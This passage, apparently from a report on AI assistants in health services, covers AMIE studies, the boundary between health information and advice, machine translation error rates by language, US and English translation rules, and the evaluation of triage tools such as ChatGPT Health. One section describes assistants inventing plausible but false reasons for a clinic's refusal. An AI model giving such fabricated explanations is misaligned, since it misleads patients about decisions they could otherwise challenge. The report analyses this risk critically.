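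This is good evidence that software can take a history and mostly stay within such limits, but weak evidence that it does so better than clinicians. Google had designed the study's unusual way of working around its software, and the clinicians had no training in it. Doctors learn to discuss possible diagnoses while they take a history, but here they had to avoid doing so. Vedadi and colleagues, whose study Google's parent company funded, warn against treating the results as a measure of how clinicians perform in practice.

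The physician's approval made someone accountable but did not reliably improve the advice. Physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 6.7% of scenarios and made them worse in 21.7%. The reviewing physicians also wanted more options than approving a message or arranging a follow-up, including a way to call an ambulance. A patient who types that he has crushing chest pain should not have to wait for someone to open his file, so an assistant that withholds advice needs an exception for emergencies, with a fixed message that clinicians have written in advance.

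Google has since tested AMIE with real patients under looser restrictions. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, worded tentatively as matters to raise with their doctor. A physician watched every chat live, could stop it, and corrected any errors with the patient straight afterwards. No chat had to be stopped, and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual one in 90% of cases. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. The results do not show what would happen without a physician watching, and a health service could hardly afford one for every chat.

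### Sentences that act as advice

g-AMIE's limits depend on being able to tell information from advice, and people disagree about where one ends and the other begins. When three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations, they agreed on 80%. The difficult sentences are often true and sound general, but some of the people who read them will be exceptions.

| Sentence | A patient for whom it is misleading | What that patient may do |
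|---|---|---|
| "Breast lumps are usually harmless." | A woman whose lump is cancer | Put off seeing a doctor |
| "Your haemoglobin is in the normal range." | A man whose level has dropped sharply since last year, perhaps from slow bleeding | Stop asking why he is tired |
| "Most coughs clear up within a few weeks." | A smoker who is coughing up blood | Wait a few weeks |
| "Do not eat before your operation." | A person with diabetes having eye surgery under local anaesthetic | Fast needlessly and risk low blood sugar |

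The last example resembles a real mistake reported in *Editing with AI* (2025). Doctors in India corrected AI-written answers for cataract patients, and some of the answers contained fasting instructions that suit a general anaesthetic but not a local one.

A leaflet can say that "breast lumps are usually harmless" without giving medical advice, because it is not replying to anyone. If a woman has just described her lump and an assistant answers with the same sentence, she will reasonably assume that it took her description into account and that her lump is harmless. Deciding whether it is harmless requires a clinical judgement about her lump, which a general statement about breast lumps does not provide.

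A useful test of a general health statement is to imagine a patient for whom it is wrong and ask what she would do after reading it. If she would stay at home, the statement is in effect advice, even if it sounds general. "Most breast lumps are harmless, but a doctor should examine any new one" passes the test because a patient with a harmful lump would still be sent to a doctor who could identify it. The test favours caution, but every unnecessary visit takes an appointment from someone else. How cautious to be is a question for triage.

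Some of g-AMIE's replies were borderline. After a patient gave a blood pressure reading, it suggested keeping a more detailed log and added "for now, that's fine". The remark was probably about the log, but a worried patient could think it meant her blood pressure was fine. In another scenario, a patient asked a nurse practitioner about the term "complete mole" in her pathology report after a miscarriage. The nurse explained that it is a kind of abnormal pregnancy, then said that it can be associated with cancer and recommended that someone monitor her hormone levels. Stopping at the definition would have been unkind and possibly dangerous. A clinician can go beyond a definition because she is qualified to judge what should happen next and is accountable for that judgment. An assistant that does the same may also become a medical device in law.

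### Invented reasons

Suppose the woman with the kidney result asks the assistant why the clinic returned her referral. It replies that her kidney function is only mildly reduced and that specialists have to put sicker patients first. The answer is polite and medically sensible, but it is false. The clinic returned the referral because it had no urine test result. If she believes the assistant, she will give up instead of handing in a sample.

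An AI assistant can give a patient the wrong reason for a clinic's refusal even though nobody programmed it to deceive people. If its language model has not been given the clinic's reason, it will produce whatever usually explains such refusals. The explanation can also be wrong if the same model made the decision, because it is a new piece of text and nothing guarantees that it matches the calculation behind the result. People also make up reasons after the event, but a receptionist can say that she does not know and go and ask.

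A justification can also be logical but rest on a faulty record. In one g-AMIE consultation, the note left out the patient's pain in the upper right of the abdomen, a typical sign of an inflamed gallbladder, and then gave reasons why an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. A physician would have had to compare the note with the transcript to find the mistake, because the justification seemed sound on its own.

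The service can fix this by saving the reason for each decision when it makes the decision, so that the assistant looks the reason up instead of composing one. The record would include the result, the exact rule and its version, the facts used, and the person or system that applied the rule. The woman would then read that the clinic returned her referral on 4 May because its rules require a urine test from the past three months and the form contained none. She can check both the rule and whether the form was missing a test. If she had the test in April, she knows what to dispute and whom to send the result to.

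The assistant should quote the rule word for word, with any plain-language version beside it, because a paraphrase can go wrong in the same ways as a rewritten letter. *SafeLLM* (2026) offers some support for quoting. It tested a system that extracts passages from clinical guidelines instead of rewriting them. Reviewers rated 95.8% of the system's answers as relevant and found no major omissions, though one answer about kidney-stone pain left out a criterion on the stone's size and position. Looking up a guideline is easier than explaining a decision about a person, but both depend on finding the right source and keeping its wording.

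With a rules-based algorithm, the service can check the stated reason by running the rules again with the urine result added. If the referral still fails, something else was also blocking it. When a language model has ranked or refused the patient, the service has no written rule to quote. It can store the model's inputs and outputs, and change one fact at a time to see whether the output changes, but it may never be able to give her the reason. That counts against using such a model for decisions that patients have a right to challenge.

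If staff record an inaccurate reason for a decision, the assistant will repeat it to the patient. For example, a clinic that is short of appointments may write "does not meet criteria" when it actually has no room. If the record gives no reason, the assistant should tell the patient so and send the question to a member of staff who can find out.

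## Translating for patients and staff

An assistant's explanation of a letter helps only if the patient can read the explanation. About a million people in the UK speak English poorly or not at all, according to NHS England's 2025 framework for improving translation and interpreting. They are more likely than other people to be in poor health, and they find care harder to get. When the framework came out, the NHS App was available only in English, so they could not use it to book appointments or order prescriptions.

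Translation deals with written text and interpreting with live speech. A translator can look up a word, and a colleague can check the result before the patient sees it. An interpreter has only seconds to produce each sentence but can hear the speaker's tone and ask what they meant. An AI assistant that chats with patients in writing has some of the drawbacks of both. It cannot see a patient put her hand to her chest, and it replies too fast for anyone to check the wording.

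A translation needs more checking when a mistake could do more harm. Bad directions to a clinic may waste a patient's afternoon, while a wrong dose can poison her. Many documents contain both kinds of text, so they can't simply be sorted into safe and risky ones. NHS England's framework describes a Romanian-speaking family whose child needed an MRI scan under general anaesthetic. The hospital knew that they needed translations but sent its letters in English. The parents worked out the date, time and place, but not that the child had to fast, so the hospital cancelled the scan. It then lost the referral, which caused an 11-week delay, and when it rebooked the scan the child had again not fasted. The child, who had cancer, later died, although there was no suggestion that an earlier diagnosis would have prevented this. A service that classed the whole appointment letter as low-risk because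 most of it was about logistics would have missed the fasting instruction.

### Accuracy by language

Much of the evidence comes from hospital discharge instructions. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) asked native speakers to rate Google Translate's versions of 20 common phrases. Accuracy was 94% in Spanish, 90% in Tagalog, about 82% in Korean and Chinese, 77.5% in Vietnamese, 67.5% in Farsi and 55% in Armenian. The free tool was therefore quite good for Spanish speakers but too inaccurate for Armenian speakers to rely on.

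In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) studied real instructions, which are messier than stock phrases. They split 34 sets that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Professional translators and an AI system each translated every section into four languages. Other translators scored the results without knowing which were the AI's. They counted an error as clinically impactful if it could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

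| Language | Sections with such an error, AI | Sections, professional | Whole sets with such an error, AI | Whole sets, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

One translation of a plan for a child's flare-up left out the sentence about taking rescue medication. Another turned a feeding tube into a "test tube", and a third warned of "changes in poetry" after surgery instead of "changes in sensation". More than half of the professionals' Chinese instruction sets also contained at least one error that could affect care. In Spanish, the AI did about as well as the professionals, although its sentences read less smoothly. The difference between 24% and 12% of whole sets is eight sets against four and could easily be due to chance.

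The Seattle hospital had chosen software built only for translation, partly because its staff feared that a language model would invent things. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) compared two language models, ChatGPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot, with Google Translate. Each tool translated four short sets of instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Copilot and Google Translate each produced three potentially harmful translations out of 12, two in Albanian and one in Portuguese. ChatGPT-4 produced none, which is encouraging, but 12 short translations are too few to rule out a potentially harmful error in one of every ten or twenty translations.

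None of the three tools made a harmful error in Vietnamese, the language in which the Seattle system had erred in 41% of sections. The two studies used different texts, software and scorers, so a service cannot apply either study's error rate to its own letters. How widely a language is written also explains only part of the pattern. Developers have less Somali text than Spanish to train on, but Russian is widely written. *Beyond translation* (2026), a review of AI interpreting in healthcare, cites an evaluation by Kong and colleagues in which more than 90% of sentences were accurate in Spanish and Chinese. In Russian the figure was about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate, and up to 6% of instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error. The review attributes this to complexity, not to how common the language is.

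A translation tool that gets most sentences right can still make a mistake in most letters. If each sentence has a 90% chance of being right, and errors fall independently, a ten-sentence letter has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of containing no error. Roughly two letters in three would contain a mistake, though most of the mistakes might be harmless. Automatic scores cannot show which ones are. *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own results, which rest on automatic scores for two invented consultation summaries.

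Wu and colleagues used the versions available in September 2024, and the Seattle instructions date from 2023 and 2024. Today's models very likely translate better, perhaps much better in languages such as Somali. But *Fluent but not fail-safe*, a study of machine-translated radiology reports, concludes that such translations still need expert review. The errors it counted included wrong numbers and units, wrong parts of the body and changes to the meaning of a diagnosis, all of which can appear in a grammatical sentence.

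There is less evidence about live interpreting. Monash Health, a public hospital network in Melbourne where 45% of patients speak a language other than English at home, is trying out real-time AI translation in ten languages (Lagonsin, 2026, *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*). *Beyond translation* finds that even imperfect AI interpreting often reassures patients, but that clinicians worry about errors and lost nuance. The clinicians' worry deserves more weight than the patients' reassurance, because a patient who needs an interpreter cannot easily judge whether the interpreting is accurate.

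Most of these tests also cover only translation from English into the patient's language. An assistant that takes requests for care must also translate patients' messages into English. *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry* (2025) tested translation of Korean psychiatric notes into English and checked whether any error could have changed the diagnostic impression. That is the right check, but doctors' notes are tidier than a message from someone who is frightened and in pain.

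### A word that changes the urgency

Suppose a 63-year-old woman who reads only Urdu writes to her GP practice's assistant. She has had *ghabrahat* since she woke up, and she is sweating. The word can mean anxiety, a pounding heart or, as she means it, an uneasy feeling in the chest. The assistant translates her message as "I have felt anxious and sweaty since this morning," so it proposes a routine appointment in ten days. The translation "My chest has felt tight and uneasy since this morning, and I am sweating" would have led to an ambulance, because she may be having a heart attack.

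A nurse has to confirm the proposal. She isn't rushed, she has the authority to change it, and she reads the whole message, but only in English. She thinks anxiety and sweating are a fair reason for a routine appointment, so she approves it. The woman gets a reply in Urdu with the date and time. She never sees the English version, so she cannot correct it, and she may well conclude that somebody has considered her chest and isn't worried.

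The mistranslation has kept her from urgent care, although nobody decided that she should wait. The error would also be hard to find afterwards. If the practice audits its triage by comparing each rating with the English translation on file, this case will pass because the rating fits the translation. Only someone who reads Urdu and checks the original message could spot the mistake. Until someone does, the software may well mistranslate the word for other patients too.

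A triage tool can therefore be equally accurate for every message it receives in English and still under-triage more Urdu speakers than English speakers. Translation errors can also cause over-triage. A literal translation of a harmless idiom may lead the service to send an ambulance to someone with a headache, making another patient wait longer for one.

### The American rule

The United States has a binding rule on machine translation in healthcare, 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3). Its text is in *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a section of the government's online code of regulations. The rule covers health programmes that receive federal money. If they use machine translation, a qualified human translator must review the result in any of three situations:

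- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care;
- accuracy is essential;
- the source contains complex, technical or non-literal language.

Discharge instructions and consent forms need review under this rule, but directions to the car park probably do not. The Urdu message would also need review, because the woman's access to care depended on one word.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed the rule in 2022 and made it final in May 2024. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reports that the department acted because every study it had reviewed found error rates too high for real use. Those studies are now old, but the duty depends on how important the text is, not on error rates, so it will not lapse as the software improves. A hospital with an excellent Spanish system has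 to pay for the same review as one with a poor Somali system, which is hard to justify given the Seattle results.

For speech, the rule requires the provider to offer a qualified interpreter. A 2026 legal analysis on Mondaq finds that the regulations do not clearly include or exclude AI. A qualified interpreter must have demonstrated proficiency in both languages and must follow the profession's ethical principles, including confidentiality. It is not obvious how software would meet the ethical requirement. The rule also assumes that there is a source text to compare with the translation, but a chat assistant can compose its answer directly in Somali, leaving a reviewer no English original.

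The rule is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the same regulations, but only where they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. A June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, lists the affected provisions, which do not include Section 92.201, and confirms that the rest of the regulations stand.

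Enforcement of civil rights law in healthcare has narrowed, however. In July 2026 HHS ended liability for "disparate impact" under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which had let it act against policies that harmed one national or racial group more than others, even unintentionally. For example, a hospital might use translation software that works in Spanish but fails in Somali. The translation rule belongs to regulations under a different law, the Affordable Care Act, and requires a specific act of review, so a patient should not need to show unequal results to prove a breach. That probably makes the rule more important now.

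### Guidance in England

NHS England has no equivalent rule. In its framework, it acknowledges that staff already use AI translation apps widely and that the apps carry risks to accuracy and safety. It tells hospital trusts to use AI for interpreting only under a clearly defined local policy and after a risk assessment. For GP practices, the framework supplements *Interpreting and Translation Services in Primary Care*, NHS England's guidance for the bodies that pay for interpreters. NHS England last updated that guidance in 2019, before any of today's language models existed.

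The framework also promises a national briefing on AI, covering which tools are reliable in which languages, when staff should call a telephone interpreter instead, and who is liable for a mistake. These are the right topics, and guidance on the first would improve on the American rule, which treats all languages alike. But local policies can differ, and a receptionist with a worried patient at the desk needs an immediate answer, which the American rule at least provides. A sensible combination would require human review for the kinds of text the American rule covers, and let a service relax that requirement for a particular language once its own tests show that the software matches professional translators.

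### When the alternative is no interpreter

Insisting on a human translator can harm patients, because often there isn't one. The NHS spends about £75.5 million a year on translation and interpreting, but meeting the need would cost £250 million to £300 million, according to an estimate in the framework. MBRRACE-UK, a national programme that investigates the deaths of mothers and babies, reviewed the care of recent migrant women with language barriers and found that in half of the cases nobody had interpreted for them at all. Wu and colleagues cite an American study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in that language. According to Martos and colleagues, professional translation of a document usually takes days, and at best 90 to 120 minutes, by which time most families have gone home.

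Relatives often interpret when no professional is available. They may leave out bad news or not know the medical terms, and a woman cannot easily disclose abuse if her husband is interpreting. The American rule lets providers rely on a child to interpret only in an emergency when no qualified interpreter is immediately available. Providers may rely on an accompanying adult in the same situation, or if the patient asks for this in private with a qualified interpreter present.

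The objection seems right for Spanish discharge instructions. If software makes about as many serious errors as a professional, an immediate translation is better than a later one, and strictly requiring review first mostly means that the family leaves with a letter in English. On the evidence from Seattle, the objection fails for Somali. A mother who knows she cannot read a letter may ring the ward or find a neighbour who can. She has less reason to ask if a translation in her own language wrongly tells her to check the position of a test tube, and the translation may leave out the medicine her child needs with nothing to show that it is missing.

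Urgency also matters. If a man who speaks only Farsi arrives struggling to breathe, staff should use whatever translation is available, even a phone app that is wrong a third of the time. In an emergency, the American rule allows an unqualified adult, such as a relative, to interpret until a qualified interpreter arrives, who must then confirm or supplement what was said. The exception does not mention software, but the same arrangement would suit an app, because even poor translation can be better than waiting, and a qualified interpreter would still check it.

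The objection is weakest as an argument for spending less on interpreters, because it rests on a shortage that the health service could reduce. In Hampshire and the Isle of Wight, only 101 of 1,082 eligible primary care sites had language support in 2022/23. The local health board moved to a single provider and made the service simpler to use, and annual use rose from 67,375 minutes to 265,668 by 2024. Evidently, poor access explained much of the earlier low use.

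### Checking before harm

The safeguard that takes the least work is to have a person check a translation once and then reuse it. GP practices around Frimley, in southern England, used AI to translate their appointment reminders into six languages, including Urdu and Polish, and bilingual NHS staff corrected the results. The practices reported fewer missed appointments, although NHS England gives no figures. The same method could be used for much riskier text. In the Seattle study, 27 of the 34 sets of instructions consisted entirely of standard templates, which professionals could have translated before any family needed them.

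It would also have helped the woman with *ghabrahat*. If the assistant had begun with fixed questions about danger signs, as NHS Pathways does on the telephone, it would have asked her in professionally translated Urdu whether she had pain or tightness in her chest. She would have answered yes or no, which leaves very little to mistranslate.

Back-translation means translating the text back into the original language and comparing it with the original. A nurse who reads English would notice a "test tube" or "changes in poetry" immediately, and a missing sentence too if she compares carefully. But back-translation can hide some errors. For example, the software might leave the English word "once" in a Spanish instruction to take a tablet once a day, although *once* means eleven in Spanish. The back-translation may still read "once a day", leading the nurse to approve the instruction. Neither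 Martos and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues measured how many errors back-translation would have caught, so a service that relies on it should test it by deliberately adding errors to translations.

How a patient can check a translation depends on who is speaking. When staff give instructions, they can ask the patient to say in her own words what she will do. Asking the Romanian family "What will your child eat on the morning of the scan?" would have revealed their misunderstanding. "Do you understand the letter?" might not have, because they thought they did. When the patient describes symptoms, the assistant can show her what it has recorded and ask her to correct it, but it must translate this from the English text that the nurse will read. If it only repeats her own Urdu, she will confirm it and the mistake in the English will remain. Even a back-translation from the English can miss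 the mistake, since "anxious" could come back as *ghabrahat*. It is safer to ask her where she feels it. Google's g-AMIE showed patients a summary to correct, but that study did not test this step across languages.

The last safeguard is a switch to a human interpreter, which the patient should be able to request at any point in her own language. The assistant should also make the switch itself when the conversation turns to consent, medication or a possible emergency, or when the patient uses a language in which the service has not tested the assistant. In an emergency it should call for help first. This safeguard depends more on staffing than on software, because an interpreter has to be available to answer. Nottingham's hospitals built up their own team of 87 interpreters, who cover 59 languages and 25,000 bookings a year, and saved almost £1 million between 2015 and 2021 compared with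 earlier costs. They plan to prioritise face-to-face interpreting for the riskiest conversations and use the telephone for routine ones. Software could take some of the routine work and free interpreters for patients like the woman with *ghabrahat*, if something in the first few messages shows that she needs one.

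## Proposing how urgently a patient should be seen

Once a service understands what a patient has written, someone has to work out how soon she needs care and who should provide it. An assistant can propose an answer within minutes, but the proposal is harder to check than a translation because there is no original text to compare it with. Often nobody knows whether the proposed urgency was right until a clinician examines the patient or she gets worse.

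### From questions to a service

A 29-year-old woman might type that her stomach hurts. The cause may be indigestion, but it could also be an ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding. The assistant asks where the pain is, when it began and whether she could be pregnant, and each answer affects what it should ask next. If the pain is low on one side and her period is late, the assistant should stop asking questions and tell her to go to hospital.

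The assistant converts the patient's answers into a level of urgency, such as "within 24 hours". A rules-based algorithm does this by finding the rule that matches the answers. A language model without such rules recommends urgent care when a dangerous cause is likely enough, so it has an implicit threshold even if nobody chose one. The assistant then matches the level of urgency to a service, which may depend on the time of day. For a patient who should be seen today, it may suggest a GP at 10 am but an urgent treatment centre at 10 pm.

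The products that GP practices in England use often mix these methods. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026), which sets out plans for an evaluation by the University of Oxford and the research institute RAND Europe, describes tools that combine machine learning with written clinical rules. These tools may draw on the patient's message, her medical record and the service's capacity. Capacity can reasonably influence the choice of service, but it should not affect the urgency level. If the software rated fewer patients as urgent on busy days, the records would not show the urgent needs that the service had failed to meet.

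### The NHS App tool

NHS England's triage tool, My NHS GP, can send patients to a GP appointment, a pharmacy, an emergency department or a community service, or advise self-care. The 29% fall in phone queues was at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a Sussex practice with 23,000 patients across four rural sites. NHS England reports that patients there were as satisfied as before. NHS England plans to offer the tool to more than 200,000 patients by mid-2027, before the full rollout in April 2028. Patients will still be able to phone their practice.

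*NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool*, an article in the GP magazine Pulse, reports that by July 2026 NHS England had not published how many patients used the tool, whether they had simply switched from phoning to filling in an online form, or whether the practice had less work overall. Many patients may keep phoning, since only 49% of people in a Health Foundation survey said they would be willing to use the tool.

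In one mode, the tool gives clinicians information to help them prioritise care, and a clinician still has a decision to make. In the other, it directs the patient to a service. The patient then acts on the tool's result, and if that result is self-care, a clinician may never see the request.

NHS England has not made clear publicly who checks those results. *The NHS App, from digital front door to lifelong companion* (Clow and Hope, 2026), an NHS blog post, says that AI-assisted triage "will include clinical review" but does not explain what the review involves. A clinician might approve each result before the patient sees it, which would rule out instant answers at midnight unless a clinician was on duty. A clinician might instead look at results afterwards, when some patients will already have followed the advice. Or clinicians might review only the questions and a sample of results, which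 is useful quality control but does not make anyone responsible for a particular patient's case.

An early prototype in the same post suggests the app's designers want it to work quickly. Alex, a fictional 39-year-old with diabetes, has had a cough for four weeks. Within a few minutes, the app asks him questions, refers him for diagnostic tests and prompts him to book them. This is only an illustration, but those few minutes leave little time for a clinician to consider the referral first.

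Shaw and colleagues write that final decisions in AI triage are still subject to human review, and that fully automated triage is not widespread in the NHS. However, according to Digital Health's *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App*, one product already offers instant booking after triage. NHS England should therefore publish a list of the triage outcomes that can reach a patient before a clinician has seen them. Whether self-care is on the list matters most, because a patient wrongly told to stay at home may never meet anyone who can correct the mistake.

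### ChatGPT Health

The best-known test of whether a language model can judge urgency used a consumer product, ChatGPT Health, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for health questions that launched in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it that month with 60 vignettes (short descriptions of invented patients). Half of the vignettes gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other half added test results and vital signs to the same cases. According to *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system where the researchers work, three physicians agreed on the right urgency for each vignette using guidelines from 56 medical societies.

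The researchers submitted every vignette in 16 versions and got 960 responses. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now.

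ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than needed in 33 of 64 responses (52%) to cases that clearly required the emergency department. In one case, a 36-year-old with asthma had been wheezing for 12 hours despite four doses from an inhaler, and blood tests pointed to approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also recommended more urgent care than needed (over-triage) in 65% of responses to cases that patients could safely monitor at home.

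The 52% figure is based on 64 responses to only four vignettes about two illnesses, as Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. The 16 versions of each vignette described the same illness, so they are more like one patient asking 16 times than 16 different patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and a severe allergic reaction, and all 128 of ChatGPT Health's responses were correct.

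Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the 60 vignettes to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They presented each case in four formats and did not use the 16 versions. On the four emergency vignettes, under-triage varied threefold.

| How the researchers presented the case | How the model had to answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | A letter, with an explanation and a confidence score | 17% |
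| Original wording without the answer instructions | In its own words | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | In its own words | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

Accuracy across all 60 vignettes, by contrast, stayed between 79% and 84%, so the format mattered most for the emergencies. When the models answered the rewritten messages in their own words, none of the supposed failures included advice to stay at home or wait for weeks. For ketoacidosis described only by symptoms, the typical answer was to check blood sugar and ketones now, see someone today, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient could not check them. Two language models scored this answer as C because they ignored the conditional part. A physician who reviewed a sample rated 20 of 23 answers as safe and disagreed that the asthma patient had to go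 to hospital immediately.

Requiring a model to answer with a letter can also make its answer less cautious. In a smaller experiment, the same researchers used an asthma case of their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department in 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but recommended it all 25 times when it answered in its own words. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

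The replication also has limits. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in Australia. Because each format produced a new answer, they also cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the scoring treated it. The fairest conclusion is that nobody knows what share of emergencies ChatGPT Health misses, and that 52% is a poor estimate of it. In every format, when the asthma patient gave only symptoms, most answers still recommended less urgent care than the emergency department. The physicians disagreed about whether that advice was wrong.

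The dispute matters for health services because "be seen today" is good advice only if the patient can be seen today. If the practice's appointments are gone by 8.30, the patient may wait until tomorrow or give up. A service's own triage tool must also end with one disposition, much as the original test required a single letter, but the patient can answer questions first, which the test did not allow.

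### Choosing the threshold

A model can under-triage because it fails to recognise danger, or because it recognises the danger but recommends urgent care too rarely. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tried to distinguish these causes using the same vignettes. They start from a standard result in decision theory. Let *p* be the probability that a patient needs emergency care, and let a missed emergency be *k* times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital. The expected harm is *k* × *p* if the patient stays at home and 1 − *p* if they are sent to hospital, so sending them is better whenever *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*). This threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, if a missed emergency is ten times as bad, and 50% if both errors are equally bad.

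The researchers asked each model for the probability of an emergency and, in a separate conversation, for a recommendation. They used both sets of answers to work out the value of *k* that best fitted the model's behaviour. All the models tested, including GPT-5-mini, which is reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, were good at ranking the cases by risk. Each model gave the emergency a higher probability than the non-emergency in at least 95% of such pairs.

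ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly half, without increasing unnecessary referrals. Much of the problem therefore seems to have been the threshold for sending a patient to hospital.

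This evidence is weaker than it looks because the emergencies in the main analysis all come from the same four vignettes. The threshold also cannot fully explain the missed emergencies, since ChatGPT Health caught fewer than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms. Nobody can check why, because OpenAI no longer offers the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested.

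The more useful finding for a health service is that the implied value of *k* differed between models and changed with the amount of reasoning they did. A supplier that replaces one model with another may therefore change how readily patients reach urgent care, without anyone at the service deciding to. There is no single correct value, and Yamin and colleagues note that a remote clinic and a crowded city hospital could reasonably choose different ones. The choice is a policy about whose needs to risk neglecting, so a named person should make it, write it down and test whether the software follows it.

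Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are emergencies. If its tool under-triages 5% of the emergencies and over-triages 10% of the other requests, it will miss 5 emergencies and send 990 other patients to faster care than they need. Only 95 of the 1,085 requests it rates as emergencies, fewer than one in ten, will be emergencies.

Overall accuracy is almost useless for judging such a tool. This one is right about 90% of the time, but a tool that rated nobody as an emergency would be right 99% of the time while missing all 100 emergencies.

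If a lower threshold reduced missed emergencies from 5 to 2 but doubled over-triage to 20%, another 990 patients would get unnecessarily fast care so that 3 more patients with emergencies could get help in time, or 330 for each emergency. Many people would accept this if the service had spare capacity. It is much harder to justify if the extra patients fill the emergency department and delay others who are as ill as those 3. The software cannot determine which situation applies unless someone measures it.

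### Missing questions and irrelevant details

A threshold is of little use if the assistant applies it before the patient has given enough information. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) rebuilt 500 cases from medical conversations and patients' questions, and revealed the information in each case over up to three messages. After each message, a model had to respond to what the patient had said so far. The right response could be to ask for more information or to recommend self-care, a routine visit or urgent care.

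Eleven models answered 269 messages. When they should have asked for more information, they did so only 19% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and clear about what to do raised the rate to 33.5%. Most often they recommended a routine visit instead. In one example, a person wrote only that they felt dizzy and asked what to do. GPT-5.5 gave self-care advice, then a long list of emergency signs, and put its questions at the very end, where the person might never reach them.

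The models also made different kinds of mistakes. With the short instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in about 10% of the cases that needed it, but recommended seeing a professional in 57% of the cases that called for self-care or more questions. Gemini Pro made that second mistake in only 15% of cases, but failed to recommend a professional in 64% of the cases that needed one. A service choosing between these models is therefore also choosing a triage policy, which it could miss if it compared only their average scores.

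These figures are approximate, because GPT-5.5 helped to build the cases and classified all the answers, and a length limit may have cut off the important part of about 9% of them. The failure to ask questions is easier to fix than most failures, because a health service can make its tool ask about danger signs before proposing anything.

Sensitivity to irrelevant wording is harder to fix. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with physicians on whether patients could look after themselves, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. The researchers rewrote cases to change or remove the patient's gender, or to make the tone more emotional or more hesitant. On the original cases, OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). Its accuracy fell by 10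 percentage points when the patient described the same problem in more colourful language.

A change of tone can also change the medical meaning, so the researchers looked separately at cases where the physicians' majority recommendation had stayed the same. In those cases, the physicians' average accuracy barely changed, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points and two other models' fell by 13 or more. Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. All five models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

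However, ChatGPT Health was not reliably consistent in January 2026. In borderline cases, adding a remark that played down the symptoms raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3% to 13%. In one vignette, a patient had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. All 16 responses included a message with crisis line details when the vignette contained only symptoms, but none of the 16 did when it also contained laboratory results and vital signs. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex, but there were too few errors to rule one out.

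An AI assistant in a public service should not propose different levels of urgency for two people with the same illness because one writes calmly or has a husband who thinks she is making a fuss. That would be unfair as well as inaccurate. The service can test for this before launch by submitting the same case as many different people might describe it, and should repeat the test whenever the model changes.

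Real messages are messier than these rewrites. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) sorted 300 questions that patients had sent to a medical website into self-care, a routine visit, urgent review and emergency. The best of six small or older models scored 0.475 on a scale where 1 is perfect and each category counts equally. When two models agreed on self-care, they were usually right, but their agreement on urgent review was not dependable. Zhou and Li conclude that such models can help staff prioritise messages and choose which to review, but should not work alone. Two researchers determined the correct answers by reading the messages, and the patients' actual outcomes are unknown.

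### Following a nurse's guideline

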